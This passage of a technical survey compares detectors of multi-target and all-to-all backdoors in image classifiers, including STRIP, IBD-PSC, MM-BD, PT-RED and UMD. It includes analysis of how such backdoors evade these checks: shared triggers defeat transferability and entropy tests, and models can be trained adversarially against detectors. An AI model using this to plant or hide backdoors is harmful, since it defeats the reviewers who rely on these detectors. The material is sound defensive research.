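| 1 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 12.1 ± 10.2 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| 2 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 46.6 ± 12.0 | 5.9 ± 8.6 | 4.6 ± 5.7 | 86.0 ± 4.1 |
| 5 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 53.9 ± 12.0 | 43.0 ± 35.6 | 58.9 ± 13.2 | 78.4 ± 5.3 |
| 8 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 51.6 ± 34.0 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 81.2 ± 3.0 |
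| 10 | 86.7 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 4.6 | 72.5 ± 9.1 | 85.4 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 3.7 |

With ten targets, none of the four checks stopped even a fifth of the attacks that had worked before, and the Victim and the Beneficiary made almost no difference. With two targets, however, that check and IBD-PSC still removed most of the backdoor, so a second target is not enough to defeat every check of this kind.

Wang, Tian and colleagues attribute the failures of Anti-Backdoor Learning and the Victim and the Beneficiary to the same false assumption about learning speed. That assumption cannot fully explain the results, because with two targets, 86.0 per cent of attacks still worked under one method and 4.6 per cent under the other. How the defender handles suspicious images after finding them must matter too. Wang, Tian and colleagues also lowered the learning rate for the unlearning step in Anti-Backdoor Learning,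 because the official rate greatly reduced accuracy even on a model without a backdoor. The lower rate was enough to remove a backdoor with one target but may have been too low for several.

The averages for IBD-PSC at five and eight targets combine very different results. The standard deviation was about 35 percentage points, so the defence nearly removed the backdoor in some runs and did little in others. The researchers assigned source classes to targets at random in these runs, and some assignments may have been easier to detect. With ten targets they always used the next-class rule, and the results varied much less.

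To compare SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC with the other defences, Wang, Tian and colleagues used each one to pick out 1 per cent of the training images, then applied the unlearning step from Anti-Backdoor Learning. Both methods were designed to filter incoming images, and these figures do not measure how well they do that. An attack success rate of 72.5 per cent for IBD-PSC therefore does not mean that it would let 72.5 per cent of triggered images through. Some of the failure may come from the unlearning step, because 500 poisoned images from a ten-target backdoor contain only about 50 examples of each class pair, and the network has to unlearn ten pairs instead of one rule.

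Hou, Feng and colleagues applied their check to training data, removed every image it flagged and trained a new model on the rest. In three single-target attacks at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the check found all the poisoned images, and the new models had attack success rates below 1 per cent. The drawbacks were that the check also removed between about 3,000 and 4,100 clean images by mistake, and that the new models' clean accuracy was only 86.0 to 89.3 per cent. Nobody appears to have repeated this procedure with an all-to-all backdoor, which would be a fairer test of the check.

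### The exception at low poisoning rates

Anti-Backdoor Learning did badly with two or more targets at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, but it worked well when the rate was very low. At 0.2 per cent, it reduced attack success to between 2.3 and 3.6 per cent for two, five, eight and ten targets. With ten targets, attack success after the defence was 10.3 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent and 44.1 per cent at 0.6 per cent.

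At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack with ten targets was weak even without a defence, succeeding 43.8 per cent of the time. Further training alone might remove a backdoor that the network had barely learned, but SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC used the same unlearning step on the same number of images and still left success rates of 37.9 and 35.0 per cent. Anti-Backdoor Learning may have picked out more of the poisoned images than they did, although that would be surprising if the network learned those images more slowly than the clean ones.

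Any low success rate for a class-dependent backdoor is hard to interpret, because the attack works only if the model recognises the picture. A defence that damages the classifier will therefore reduce attack success as well. Wang, Tian and colleagues compare the defences by attack success alone, so a user would need to see the clean accuracy after each defence before choosing one.

The low-rate result gives defenders little reassurance. An attacker who wants a reliable ten-target backdoor would use more poison anyway, and the defence had already lost much of its effect at 0.6 per cent.

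### When each target has its own trigger

Wang, Tian and colleagues also tested IBD-PSC against One-to-N to find out whether the number of targets or the shared trigger caused the failures. They used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate as before.

| Targets | One trigger, target depends on the class | Separate trigger for each target (One-to-N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | below 40% |
| 5 | 43.0% | below 40% |
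| 8 | 51.6% | below 40% |
| 10 | 72.5% | below 40% |

Both models had ten targets, but the defence left far more of the class-dependent backdoor intact. Wang, Tian and colleagues explain that a One-to-N network still overfits to each trigger, so its prediction stays stable when the defender amplifies the layers.

This is the most direct comparison between the two kinds of multi-target backdoor, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. An attack that works up to 40 per cent of the time is still dangerous, and the comparison omits how often One-to-N worked before the defence. When Yin and colleagues extended One-to-N to all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it succeeded only about 60 per cent of the time with no defence. If the attack was similarly weak here, IBD-PSC reduced its success rate by less than the table suggests.

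The proof behind IBD-PSC does not predict success against One-to-N either. In the proof, the features of each class form a cloud of points, and the target's cloud must be more spread out than any other. Amplifying the features then moves every image towards the class with the widest cloud, so a triggered image keeps its label and a clean one loses it. Only one class can have the widest cloud, so with two targets the proof implies that images would move from one target to the other, whether or not the targets share a trigger. Any success against One-to-N must therefore come from the overfitting that the experiments show.

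Tests of STRIP provide better evidence that separate triggers leave the shortcut intact. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 model, each shaped like a digit and with its own target class. All ten worked 100 per cent of the time. For most of the targets, STRIP separated triggered images from clean ones perfectly. In the worst case, the target "airplane", it missed 0.1 per cent of triggered images and wrongly rejected 0.5 per cent of clean ones. The outlier test in Neural Cleanse would fail on this model because every class is a target, but STRIP still works because it checks each image separately.

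STRIP depends on the trigger surviving when the input is blended with other images. In tests by Hou, Feng and colleagues, it scored an AUROC of 0.469 against a single-target WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing. Blending probably disrupts WaNet's slight warping of the image. Marksman's faint triggers also got past STRIP. An attacker can therefore evade this check by choosing a trigger that blending disrupts, however many targets the backdoor has.

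How quickly a network learns an example may be a less dependable sign of poisoning when there are many separate triggers. Anti-Backdoor Learning would probably miss the random patches that Schneider and colleagues planted for 1,000 classes, because the network learned them late.

More targets could also mean more false alarms. In single-target BadNets models, Hou, Feng and colleagues found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 72.7 per cent of clean images from the target class, compared with 29.0 per cent of those from other classes. If every class has its own trigger, the higher rate might apply to all of them. IBD-PSC had much lower rates in the same models, at 0.2 and 1.9 per cent, but in models backdoored with WaNet it flagged 69.2 per cent of clean images from the target class.

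### One target, but only for some source classes

A backdoor can depend on the source class and still have only one target, which helps to separate the two causes of failure. Gao and colleagues built one whose trigger made the model classify images from seven classes, including airplanes and frogs, as "horse". The trigger worked on 98.2 per cent of images from those classes, but on only 19.7 per cent of ships and 12.4 per cent of trucks. Gao and colleagues compare this backdoor to an all-to-all attack and say that STRIP is not meant to stop it.

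The entropy of triggered images still differed visibly from that of clean ones, and the images with the lowest entropy were the most likely to carry the trigger. But Gao and colleagues conclude that STRIP seems ineffective here unless the defender already has triggered examples. The simplified model above may explain why the result is mixed. A blend keeps the label "horse" if the network recognises any of the seven source classes or a horse, but loses it if the network recognises a ship or a truck.

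Hou, Feng and colleagues tested a similar attack, TaCT, against several detectors. STRIP scored an AUROC of 0.431, SCALE-UP 0.614 and IBD-PSC 0.986, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a single target, requiring the model to recognise the source class was therefore enough to defeat STRIP but not IBD-PSC. This fits IBD-PSC's good result with two targets, and suggests that IBD-PSC fails only when the triggered images are spread over more classes.

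All 13 attacks in the IBD-PSC experiments had one target per model. Hou, Feng and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, but always in separate models. They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the network to be less certain about triggered images when the defender amplifies its layers. With the BadNets patch, the mildest version of this attack reduced clean accuracy to 83.2 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent for a clean model, and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.877. An attacker could instead use an all-to-all mapping, which also weakens the overfitting that the detector relies on but hardly reduces clean accuracy.

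Some recent detectors have been tested on all-to-all attacks, but they examine the trained model instead of each incoming image. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) uses 700 all-to-all models, covering ten attacks, seven kinds of network and two datasets. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) looks for anomalies in the last layer's weights, and an all-to-all attack leaves such anomalies in every class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for a trigger using images from one source class at a time, so a trigger with a different target for each class can still work on all the images used in a search.

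### Separate groups within one label

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, use the network's internal features instead of the stability of its predictions. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then examines the training images one label at a time. As Hou, Feng and colleagues describe it, activation clustering splits each label's images into two groups by the similarity of their features and treats the smaller group as poisoned. Spectral signatures find the direction in which the features vary most and flag the images furthest out along it.

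Both methods examine each label separately, so neither needs the backdoor to have a single target. They do need the poisoned images within a label to differ clearly from the genuine ones. In a trigger-dependent backdoor with fixed triggers, the images falsely labelled "truck" all carry the trigger for "truck", which should make their features similar. Marksman escapes spectral signatures, but its triggers vary from image to image.

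An all-to-all backdoor may not escape these methods either. Under the next-class rule, the images labelled "deer" are genuine deer and triggered cats. The poisoned images share a trigger and a source class, so they could form a separate cluster. In the plots by Li and colleagues, images with the same trigger did not cluster under this rule, but those plots show all classes together. Activation clustering examines one label at a time, so the plots don't show whether it would separate the poisoned images.

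The mapping does change the size of the group. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 250 poisoned images from each class, false labels make up 31 per cent of the target class in a single-target backdoor but only 5 per cent of each class in an all-to-all one. If the poisoned images are a share ε of a label and their average features lie a distance d from those of the genuine images, the gap between the two groups adds

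ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance in that direction. This is 0.21d² for the single target and 0.05d² for the all-to-all backdoor, about four and a half times less. The ordinary variety among pictures of deer could then hide the gap, and a method that always splits a label in two might separate deer in grass from deer in snow. Whether the method works would depend on how far apart the network places deer and triggered cats, as well as on the poisoning rate.

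These two methods therefore fail for different reasons than STRIP or Anti-Backdoor Learning, so a defender with access to the training data has some reason to try them even if the stability checks find no backdoor.

### A detector that reads only the outputs

A user who cannot see the training data or the weights can still look for unusual patterns in a model's outputs. In meta-neural Trojan detection, for example, the defender trains some clean and some backdoored models, feeds them all the same inputs and trains a small classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs. The defender then applies this classifier to the suspect model's outputs.

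Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) used a class-dependent backdoor against this detector in *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*. They used handwritten digits, a small square as the trigger and the next-class rule. They present the attack as a new class of backdoor, although Gu and colleagues had used the same rule on the same dataset in 2017.

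The detector identified the ordinary version of this backdoor 96.3 per cent of the time, so a class-dependent mapping does not hide a backdoor from a detector trained on similar examples. Rajabi and colleagues then trained the backdoored model to produce outputs that the detector could not distinguish from those of a clean model. The detection rate fell to 0 per cent, and the AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.495, so changing the detection threshold would not have helped.

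The attack evaded the detector because the attacker trained the model against it, not because of the number of targets. Rajabi and colleagues say that the same training also works for single-target backdoors. It requires an attacker who controls the training process, and in this experiment it reduced clean accuracy to 90.2 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent for a clean model. A user who tested a digit classifier would probably notice the difference.

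The attack success rate of 96.8 per cent was higher than the clean accuracy, which is unusual for an all-to-all backdoor. The model evidently could identify most of the digits it misclassified without the trigger, since it mapped triggered digits to the right targets. It may sometimes have responded to clean digits as if they carried the trigger. If so, many of its errors on clean digits would be one digit too high, and a defender could find signs of the backdoor there.

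## Can each class be judged without comparing it with the others?

An outlier test needs some classes that are not targets. A detector can avoid this requirement by scoring each class separately and comparing the score with a fixed threshold, which should work even if every class is a target. The defender then has to justify the threshold without using the suspect model's other classes. These detectors have done well against backdoors with a separate trigger for each target, but most would probably miss a backdoor with one trigger and several targets.

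### Expected transferability

*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) starts with classifiers that have only two classes, such as those that diagnose a disease. An outlier test is useless for these because both classes may be targets and two scores are too few to show what is normal.

One method tests whether a change found for one image also works on others. The defender takes a clean image and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign it to the other class. In a clean model, this change depends on the details of that image and usually has little effect on other images. In a backdoored model, the search may find the trigger or something close to it, which works on nearly every image.

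Let v*(x) be the smallest change v for which f(x + v) differs from f(x). A real search only comes close to this minimum, so the definition accepts any successful change whose size is within a small amount ε of it. An image y from the same class as x belongs to the transferable set T(x) if at least one of these changes also alters the model's answer for y. The expected transferability of class i is

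ET_i = P(Y ∈ T(X))

where X and Y are two images drawn independently from class i. If ET_i is above 1/2, the defender concludes that the other class is a target.

The defender estimates the score by repeating the search for each image from different random starting points and testing every result on the remaining images. The search for an image stops when four attempts in a row add nothing to its transferable set.

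### Why the threshold is one half

Let P_both be the probability that changes transfer in both directions between two random images, and P_none the probability that they transfer in neither. In all other cases the change transfers in one direction only, and by symmetry half of these transfers go from X to Y. Therefore

ET = P_both + ½(1 − P_both − P_none) = ½ + ½(P_both − P_none)

The score is above 1/2 exactly when transfer in both directions is more likely than no transfer at all.

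In a clean model, changes should usually not transfer, because a change that works on two images generally has to be larger than the smallest change for either one. Xiang and colleagues checked this on 50 pairs of images in each of six clean classifiers, and it held for most pairs. They also proved that P_both approaches 0 as ε shrinks. In a backdoored model, the trigger can be a near-minimal change for both images. If the trigger always works and its size is at most ε, the score is exactly 1.

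The proof that a clean model's score cannot exceed 1/2 covers only a simplified linear classifier. For real networks, the justification for the threshold is the observation about pairs of images. Still, the threshold does not have to change with the dataset. A threshold on trigger size does, because the smallest patches the search found were generally larger in images 96 pixels wide than in images 32 pixels wide, for both targets and other classes.

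### Tests with one, two and three attacks

Xiang and colleagues built two-class problems from six image datasets and gave the detector 20 clean images per class. In 170 of the models, both classes were targets, each with its own trigger. The detector identified both targets in 163 of them.

The number of false alarms depended on the kind of change the defender searched for. A search for faint changes added to the image raised none in 145 clean models, but a search for small patches raised 14. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some classes have a common feature that fits in a small patch, so adding that patch would make even a clean model assign many images to the class. They attribute most of the missed attacks to searches that did not recover the main features of the trigger.

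For a model with more classes, the defender tests each class t in turn and treats all the others as one large class. The next table shows each model's highest class score, with one model for each combination of dataset and number of attacks. Each attack had its own trigger and target, and its poisoned images came from every class except the target.

| Dataset | Classes | 1 attack | 2 attacks | 3 attacks | Clean |
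|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

All nine backdoored models score above the threshold of 1/2, and all three clean models score below it. Additional attacks did not push the scores towards the threshold. The table gives only each model's highest score, so it shows that the detector would flag the backdoored models but not that it would find every target.

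A further experiment used ten sets of five classes from CIFAR-10. Expected transferability gave the correct answer for all 30 models, of which ten had one attack, ten had two attacks and ten were clean. An outlier test based on the median absolute deviation detected six of the models with one attack and two of those with two attacks. It also flagged three of the clean models.

Apart from the two-class models, none of these tests had more than three targets. In principle, more targets should not matter, since each score depends on one class alone. Computing time may be a bigger problem, because its theoretical upper limit grows with the cube of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues point out that searches usually stop much earlier in practice and that one image per class can be enough, as it was for CIFAR-100.

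### Changes found for single images

Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, tested a similar idea on models with many more targets. Each target had its own square patch of randomly coloured pixels, four or eight pixels wide, which worked anywhere in the image. Targets made up 70 per cent of the classes in the digit, traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 models, and 30 per cent in the face-recognition models.

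The attack succeeded at least 96.7 per cent of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. It also evaded STRIP on CIFAR-10, although STRIP had worked well on Gao and colleagues' ten-trigger model. Harikumar and colleagues explain that blending can obscure a trigger that lies over the image's main object.

Their own detector works in three steps:

1. For each clean image in a small set and each class, search for a change that sends the image to that class. The search may alter only a limited region.
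2. Add this change to a second set of clean images and count how often the model predicts each class.
3. Compute the entropy of these counts. If any of the changes found for a class gives a low enough entropy, flag the class as a target.

Unlike with STRIP, the defender does not need a triggered image. A real trigger makes the classifier assign nearly all the clean images to one class, so the entropy of the predicted classes is close to 0.

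The threshold comes from a short calculation. Suppose a real trigger works on a share 1 − δ of the images. With C classes, the entropy is highest if the remaining images are spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes, which gives

H_max = −(1 − δ) · log₂(1 − δ) − δ · log₂(δ / (C − 1))

With δ = 0.1, this is 0.79 bits for ten classes and 1.01 bits for 43. A change that doesn't affect the model's predictions gives 3.32 bits on an even mix of ten classes, provided the model classifies the images correctly.

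If the search finds a trigger with the assumed success rate, the formula guarantees that the trigger will fall below the threshold, but harmless changes may fall below it too. The detector also needs only one suspicious change to flag a class, whereas expected transferability averages over all the starting images. This makes the detector more sensitive but gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

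### Finding the model but not its targets

The detector classified every model correctly, but Harikumar and colleagues tested only one clean and two backdoored models for each of four datasets. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged all four clean models as backdoored, so it was a weak baseline in this experiment.

The results for individual classes were mixed. The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged classes that are targets with the share of targets that the detector flags. A perfect score is 1. The last column gives the calculated score for a defender who flags every class.

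| Dataset | 4-pixel trigger, δ = 0.01 | 4-pixel trigger, δ = 0.1 | 8-pixel trigger, δ = 0.01 | 8-pixel trigger, δ = 0.1 | Flagging every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| German traffic signs | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| YouTube faces | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The detector identified exactly the right classes on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs and faces it did no better than flagging every class. Harikumar and colleagues explain that these two datasets contain many similar classes, and that a shortcut to one target also leads to classes close to it. In those cases, a user would learn that the model has a backdoor but not which predictions to distrust.

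The table also suggests that one threshold may not suit every dataset. A δ of 0.01 worked better for digits, and 0.1 worked much better for traffic signs and faces. Harikumar and colleagues say that they used 0.1 throughout, but the MNIST scores in their main results are those for 0.01.

The search region matters even more. When the search could alter the whole CIFAR-10 image, the detector found none of the targets. In a test with a single-target backdoor, the researchers assumed they knew where the trigger was. If the defender does not know, they suggest trying nine positions, which takes nine times as many searches. They also assume the trigger covers no more than a quarter of the image, and they leave out triggers that vary from image to image, such as Marksman's.

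### One trigger that splits the images

Both groups of researchers gave each target its own trigger, so their experiments do not show what happens when one trigger leads to several targets. A calculation suggests that both detectors would miss most such backdoors.

In the ten-class model whose trigger sends only cats to "deer", a search that starts from a cat may find the trigger, but the trigger will send only about 1/9 of the remaining images to "deer". A search that starts from any of the other eight classes will find an ordinary change that works for that image. Only 1/9 of the starting images are cats, so the backdoor contributes about 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 to the average score. Even if every search found the trigger, the score would be only about 1/9, far below the threshold of 1/2.

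More generally, let q be the share of images outside class t that the trigger sends to t. The expected transferability of t is about q², plus the small transfer that occurs in a clean model. It exceeds 1/2 only if q is above about 0.71.

Entropy has the same weakness. If the trigger divides an even mix of images equally among X targets, the entropy is log₂ X. The table shows both estimates for a perfect backdoor in a ten-class model with equal-sized source groups.

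| Targets | Largest possible q | Expected transferability (flagged above 0.5) | Entropy in bits (flagged up to 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/9 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2/9 | 0.05 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.01 | 3.32 |

By this estimate, two targets are enough to evade both tests. With ten targets, the trigger changes the label of every image, but each class still receives a tenth of them, so the entropy is 3.32 bits, the same as without the trigger.

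Harikumar and colleagues come close to describing this problem when they discuss how an attacker might evade their detector. They say it may fail if a trigger works on only part of a class, such as black cats but not other cats. They consider such a backdoor hard to build because the network would have to distinguish between, for example, two kinds of stop sign. An all-to-all backdoor creates much the same difficulty for the detector without splitting any class, since it needs only the distinctions between classes that the network learns anyway.

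Two-class models should be an exception. If one trigger swaps the two classes, each target has only one possible source class, and the trigger sends every image in that class to the target. q is then 1, so the expected transferability test should detect the backdoor. For larger models, a defender could run the test on one source class at a time, but would have to examine every class pair.

### The maximum margin

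*MM-BD* does not require a change that works on many images. Its score for a class is the largest lead that any input can give that class over all the others:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the model's raw score for class c, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The input x can be any array of pixels, even an unrecognisable one. The defender starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts each one to increase the lead, and keeps the largest lead found. This requires no clean images and took 27 seconds per model on CIFAR-10, compared with 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

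A calculation for a linear classifier shows why a target should have a high score. Suppose the classifier gives every training image a lead of at least τ for its label. Let w_s and w_t be the weights for the source and target classes, x a clean source image and v the trigger. The clean image and its poisoned copy then require

(w_s − w_t) · x ≥ τ

(w_t − w_s) · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities gives (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ, so the trigger alone gives the target a lead over the source of at least 2τ, twice the minimum for an ordinary image. *MM-BD* attributes the effect in deep networks to overfitting. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while the natural features of a class vary, so the network learns an unusually strong response to the trigger.

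The normal version of the method then applies an outlier test. It sets aside the largest score, r_max, fits a gamma distribution to the other K−1 scores and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

where H(r_max) is the share of the fitted distribution below r_max. A small p means that the largest of K−1 ordinary scores would rarely be this high, and the test flags the model if p is below 0.05. With single-target backdoors on CIFAR-10, it detected between 76.7 and 100 per cent of the models, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes. It wrongly flagged 4 of 30 clean models.

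### Ten all-to-all models

The outlier test cannot work when every class is a target, but the scores may still be higher than those of clean models. *MM-BD* checks this by comparing ten all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 with ten clean ones. In each backdoored model, every class was the source for one randomly chosen target and the target for one source.

The reported area under the ROC curve, 0.2470, covers only false positive rates from 0 to 0.25, so the highest possible value is 0.25 rather than the usual 1, and guessing would give about 0.03. The result is 98.8 per cent of the maximum, which means that a threshold would catch, on average over that range, 98.8 per cent of the target classes. The score therefore separates target classes from the others almost perfectly.

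This applies to individual classes, but a user wants a verdict on the whole model. If a threshold wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean classes and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one class in 40 per cent of clean ten-class models. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent of these models, the rate per class would have to be about 0.5 per cent. The partial area does not show how many targets the score would detect at that rate.

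The models also differ from the all-to-all backdoors of Gu and colleagues in that each class pair had its own randomly generated patch, so there were ten triggers instead of one. A network can learn a separate shortcut for each patch, and collateral damage may extend some of these shortcuts to other source classes. The experiment therefore shows that the maximum margin can work when every class is a target, but not that it can detect one trigger with ten targets.

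With a single trigger, the search has one advantage over the transferability tests. It can use any input, including one that combines the trigger with a cat's features, so the trigger doesn't need to work on other animals. But the score depends on overfitting to the trigger, and Wang, Tian and colleagues saw no sign of this in their one-trigger models with several targets. The margins may therefore be closer to those of a clean model.

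### Where a calibrated threshold comes from

The threshold of 1/2 for expected transferability is the same for every dataset. A threshold on the maximum margin must be calibrated using clean models or other knowledge of the task, a requirement the original method was meant to avoid. *MM-BD* assumes that the defender has no clean models for the task, and points out that a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. Calibration makes more sense for an organisation that inspects many models for the same task.

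The reference models also have to resemble the suspect one. *MM-BD* tests five single-target models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one example. Their margins were all much smaller than those of ordinary models. The outlier test still detected all five backdoors because it compares classes within a model, but a fixed threshold taken from ordinary models might have missed them.

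Attackers who control training can also reduce the margin deliberately. In one experiment, the attacker lowered the target class's margin and raised those of the other classes. The outlier test did not flag the model, which kept an attack success rate of 96.0 per cent and a clean accuracy of 88.8 per cent. A calibrated threshold might still have flagged it, because the other classes' scores had risen.

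A well-chosen threshold does not help if the backdoor hardly changes the score. In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues tested two older detectors on one-trigger backdoors and set their thresholds using models already known to be clean or backdoored. ABS, which looks for abnormal neuron activity, detected 90 per cent of single-target models on CIFAR-10 but only 20 per cent of all-to-all ones. K-Arm, which can find triggers that work on a single source class, detected 100 per cent of the single-target models and 45 per cent of the all-to-all ones.

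## Can a detector work out which classes are sent where?

A detector can often recover the mapping of a class-dependent backdoor if a single trigger produces the whole mapping. It searches for a trigger for every class pair, then looks for a group of pairs that respond to the same one. UMD, the main detector of this kind, found most of the multi-target backdoors in its developers' tests and identified most of the class pairs involved. It did much worse in a study that put ten triggers into each model, and it becomes slow when there are many classes.

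### One search for every class pair

PT-RED, an earlier detector, already searched by pair but still assumed a single target. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, look for the smallest change v that sends most images of class s to class t:

minimise size(v) such that f(x + v) = t for at least a share π of the images x of class s

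The search starts with no change to the image and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until it reaches the share π, set to 0.8. It looks for a faint pattern added to the image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that replaces part of it.

With ten classes, this gives 90 sizes. PT-RED takes the reciprocal of each, so the smallest triggers have the largest values. It then applies much the same test that *MM-BD* later used on its class scores. A backdoor with one target can involve at most K−1 pairs, so PT-RED sets aside the K−1 largest values and fits the gamma distribution to the rest.

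On 25 CIFAR-10 models with a faint chessboard trigger and one source class, PT-RED detected 23 backdoors when Xiang and colleagues fitted the distribution without the largest values, and 11 when they fitted it to all 90.

Neural Cleanse detected 4 of the same 25 models. Both methods detected all 25 when the backdoor had nine source classes, so searching by pair helped when there was only one source class. Neural Cleanse did much better on single-source backdoors in the *MM-BD* experiments, which used a visible patch, so the amount of collateral damage may depend on the trigger.

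None of these models had more than one target. The single-target assumption may do little harm here, because an all-to-all backdoor involves K pairs, only one more than PT-RED sets aside. Searching by pair has another problem, which also affects clean models.

### Small triggers in clean models

A change that has to work on only one source class can be smaller than one that has to work on all of them, so searching each pair of source and target classes also finds small changes that nobody planted. For example, a clean model may separate cats from dogs so narrowly that a slight change to the images makes the model classify most cats as dogs.

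Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such a weakness a natural backdoor. They define it as a fixed way of altering images that leaves them recognisable to people but makes a normally trained model misclassify them consistently. They found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in each. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the image sent 93.8 per cent of 50,000 validation images to the same class. The planted trigger they show for comparison covered 4.6 per cent of the image.

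Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training. They argue that these weaknesses are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. Users therefore have good reason to want to know about them, but a natural backdoor is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model, and a detector that treats it as such will reject models from honest suppliers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that detectors raise more false alarms on models with more natural weaknesses.

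PT-RED can correct for part of the problem. If a model already mistakes some clean automobiles for trucks, a smaller change is enough to reach 80 per cent. PT-RED estimates how large a change would have caused those mistakes and adds this to the measured size. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not help with two very similar classes that the model rarely confuses, because a tiny change may still make the model mistake one for the other.

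PT-RED's standard version raised no false alarms on 25 clean CIFAR-10 models in its original tests. In the later UMD experiments, it flagged 3 of 10 clean CIFAR-10 models and 8 of 10 clean traffic-sign models. Many traffic signs look alike, which may explain the higher number.

### Testing whether pairs share a trigger

UMD (Xiang et al., 2023) tries to tell planted backdoors from natural ones by testing each recovered trigger on other class pairs. The defender first uses 10 or 20 clean images per class to search, for every class pair, for the smallest trigger that works on 90 per cent of the source images. A higher threshold could make the search worse, because in an all-to-all model even the attacker's own trigger rarely has a success rate above the model's accuracy on clean images.

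The defender then applies each trigger to images from the other classes. If b = (s, t) is another pair and X is a random clean image of class s, the transferability from a to b is

T(a→b) = P(f(δ_a(X)) = t)

This is the share of images from b's source class that a's trigger sends to b's target class. Ten classes give 90 ordered source-target pairs, so there are 90 × 89 = 8,010 such measurements. Expected transferability, the measure used for two-class models, instead tests whether a change found for one image works on other images of the same class.

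The four-class road-sign model shows why this is useful. Its all-to-all trigger sends stop signs to "speed limit" and warning signs to "yield". A defender could search for a trigger for the pair (stop, speed limit) and then put it on warning signs.

| What the search found | Warning signs classified as "yield" | Warning signs classified as "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's trigger | nearly all | almost none |
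| A change that makes signs look like speed-limit signs | almost none | possibly many |

An ordinary change that adds features of a speed-limit sign should not make the model classify warning signs as yield signs. If it does, the model has probably learned a rule that connects the two class pairs.

Xiang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an ideal case, where the backdoor works perfectly and the search finds the best possible trigger. In that case, a trigger recovered from one backdoor pair works at least as well on any other backdoor pair as on a pair outside the backdoor. The theorem allows it to work equally well on both, so it doesn't prove that a defender can always tell backdoor pairs from other pairs. It also doesn't rule out good transfer between pairs outside the backdoor.

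Such transfer occurs, especially between pairs with the same target. It is more common when the search uses many images, because the recovered trigger tends to contain general features of the target class. The researchers suggest counting the high transfer values. In a ten-class model, a valid backdoor can produce at most 90 of them, so if there are more than 180, the defender should repeat the search with fewer images.

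### Growing a group of pairs

UMD next looks for a set S of class pairs whose triggers work on one another but not on pairs outside the set. With n pairs in S, it gives the set the score

H(S) = min over a in S of [Σ (T(a→b) + T(b→a)) / (2(n − 1))] − max over c outside S of [Σ T(b→c) / n]

The first sum covers all the other pairs b in S, and the second covers every pair b in S. The first term is high if triggers transfer well between even the worst-fitting pair in S and the rest. The second term is high if some pair outside S also responds to the triggers of the pairs in S. As in any X2X backdoor, no two pairs in S may have the same source class.

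Trying every possible set of class pairs would take too long, so UMD builds a set step by step. It starts with two pairs that transfer well and repeatedly adds the pair that gives the highest score, until there are as many pairs as classes. It then picks the highest-scoring set from those it built along the way. The defender repeats this from five starting points and uses the best result.

In an invented example, a ten-class all-to-all backdoor has ten pairs that transfer to one another at a rate of 0.9 and to all other pairs at 0.05. The set of all ten scores 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. A set of only five scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because those five also transfer to the five left out at 0.9. Without the second term, both sets would score 0.9, and UMD's score would not favour the full set. If an unrelated pair that transfers at 0.05 in both directions replaces one of the ten, the score drops to about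 −0.77.

### Comparing the group with the remaining pairs

This procedure always returns a set, even for a clean model, so the defender still has to decide whether the set is suspicious. UMD compares trigger sizes with a version of the median-based outlier test. If z is the size of the trigger for a pair, the score is

r = (median of 1/z inside S − median of 1/z outside S) / (1.4826 · MAD)

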